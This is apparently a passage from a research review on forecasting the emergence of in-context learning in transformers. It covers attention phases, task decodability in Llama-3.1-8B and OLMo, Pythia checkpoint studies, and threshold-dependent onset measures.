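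The network had two attention layers with one head each, and its accuracy rose in three steps. Three attention measures mark the phases:

- Query self-attention = A(query, query).
- Label attention = the sum of A(query, label) over the four labels.
- Pair attention = the average of A(label, its item) over the four pairs.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
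| 30–40% | Query self-attention | Query self-attention | The query alone |
| About 75% | Label attention | Query self-attention | The query and the labels, ignoring which item each belongs to |
| 100% | Pair attention | Label attention | The complete examples |

Labels help even without their items because they can rule answers out. In a simplified version with two tasks and K items, each item has two possible labels, and no two items share a label within a task. The query's correct label can't appear among the examples, so if one of its two possible labels does appear, the answer must be the other. The formula that Minegishi and colleagues derive for the accuracy simplifies to

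accuracy = ½ + 2/(K − 1)

This gives 79% for eight items but only 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit came very close to these predictions. The middle phase can vanish because the gain is small when there are many items. In the three-task version, networks with 128 or 256 classes went straight from the first plateau to the last.

All three measures changed at the same time as the jumps in accuracy, so they are coincident indicators. Pair attention is a previous-token score measured only at the labels, because each label comes directly after its item. It rose last, as previous-token attention does in most of the solvable models. First-layer label attention rose one phase earlier, but it would give no warning of the full solution in a network that skipped the middle phase.

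With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly because the heads specialised in parallel. One relied on the query alone while the other moved towards the full solution. The attention measures still showed the second head passing through the label-only pattern around step 30,000. Accuracy can therefore rise smoothly even when individual heads change abruptly.

### How clearly does a model represent the task?

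Few-shot learning requires a model to identify the task and then carry it out. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a measure of the identification step, which they call task decodability:

1. Take 100 prompts for each of several similar tasks, and record the hidden state at one layer just before the answer.
2. For each prompt, find the ten other hidden states closest to its own.
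3. Guess the task to which most of those ten belong.
4. Calculate the share of correct guesses, repeat for every layer, and use the layer with the best score.

If seven of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours come from its own task, the guess about the prompt's task is correct. A high score means the model represents the tasks distinctly.

Han and colleagues say that this quality predicts few-shot performance. This means that higher scores generally went with higher accuracy across tasks in finished models, not that the score rose first during training. In a small transformer learning four kinds of regression problem, the hidden states for each kind separated as the error on it fell. Across checkpoints of OLMo-7B, task decodability and accuracy rose gradually and together. Neither experiment showed separation or decodability increasing before performance improved.

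They also changed the encoding in Llama-3.1-8B, a fully trained model from Meta. In one group of tasks, the model had to find the first word of a given type, such as a noun, in a sentence. In the other, it had to give the result of a logical operation on two binary numbers.

| Change | Words: decodability | Words: accuracy | Binary: decodability | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
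| Further training of the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Further training of the last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Prompting that helps identify the task | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Better encoding clearly helps, but the last two rows show that it is not enough to forecast accuracy. Training the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary numbers by 40 percentage points without changing decodability. Prompting brought decodability on words close to its maximum, but accuracy reached only 34%. A forecast based on encoding alone would be wrong whenever the model's ability to carry out the task limited its accuracy.

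The score can also be low for a task that the model does well. Han and colleagues trained a transformer on several types of regression and found that the hidden states for these types overlapped heavily, apparently because one algorithm could solve most of them. The score also depends on the comparison tasks. If their inputs look different, an observer can tell the tasks apart even if the model hasn't inferred anything.

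### Abilities that arrive on different schedules

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested six in-context abilities across the public Pythia checkpoints. In the largest model, too, copying improved sharply between steps 512 and 1,000. It appeared first for common tokens and spread to rarer ones over the next few thousand steps, so the measured onset depends somewhat on which random tokens a researcher uses.

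In the word translation task, the model saw examples such as "cat -> Katze" and "owl -> Eule" and then had to translate "dog". Accuracy improved gradually until late in training, with no jump between steps 512 and 1,000. A power law described how the models' best accuracy grew with size. Niu and colleagues conclude that complex in-context abilities develop predictably, but they fitted the law to models that had already finished training. Testing whether the law predicts accuracy would require fitting it to small models and checking it against a larger one.

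The hardest task was to name a country's capital after a hypothetical swap, such as one between Canada and Germany. Accuracy fluctuated so much during training that even a smooth curve would forecast it poorly.

Niu and colleagues also looked for a common internal pattern in the largest model by splitting its final hidden state into 5,120 independent directions and measuring how strongly each favoured the correct answer. The strongest contribution peaked around step 1,000, and the number of strongly contributing directions peaked around step 20,000. The timing was similar for all six tasks. They value this consistency as a stable reference, but it makes the measure unsuitable for determining when a particular ability emerges. The peaks came at similar steps for copying, which the model learned early, and for translation, which was still improving long afterwards.

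### An onset or a curve?

For a gradual ability, the measured onset depends largely on the threshold. Suppose that few-shot accuracy rises by an equal amount with each doubling of training time, from zero at step 1,000 to 50% at step 143,000. It passes 10% at about step 2,700 and 30% at about step 19,600. Either threshold could reasonably define onset, but the second gives a step about seven times as late. Copying in Pythia doesn't have this problem, because copying accuracy rises so much between two neighbouring checkpoints that almost any threshold falls in the same interval.

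Average few-shot accuracy therefore has no natural onset, so it makes more sense to forecast its curve. The forecast would give the expected accuracy at a later token count, with a margin of error. Split-conformal prediction can also provide this margin, using past errors in accuracy instead of steps. The baseline would extrapolate the accuracy measured so far, and an internal signal would be worth tracking only if it made the forecast more accurate than that baseline. None of these studies made that comparison.

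A threshold is still useful when a practical decision depends on it, such as a developer's decision to restrict a model once it succeeds at some task 30% of the time. The forecaster can read the date off the predicted curve, but a shallow curve gives a wide range of dates. In the example above, a margin of 5 percentage points either side of 30% spans from about step 12,000 to step 32,000.

Some of the gradual growth may also come from averaging. If 19 tasks each improve suddenly but at different times, their average will rise fairly smoothly. Minegishi and colleagues saw something similar inside a single network, where accuracy changed smoothly even though one head changed abruptly. So individual tasks or heads could have onsets worth forecasting, but researchers would have to know which ones to measure. Induction is still the only case where they have scored such a forecast.
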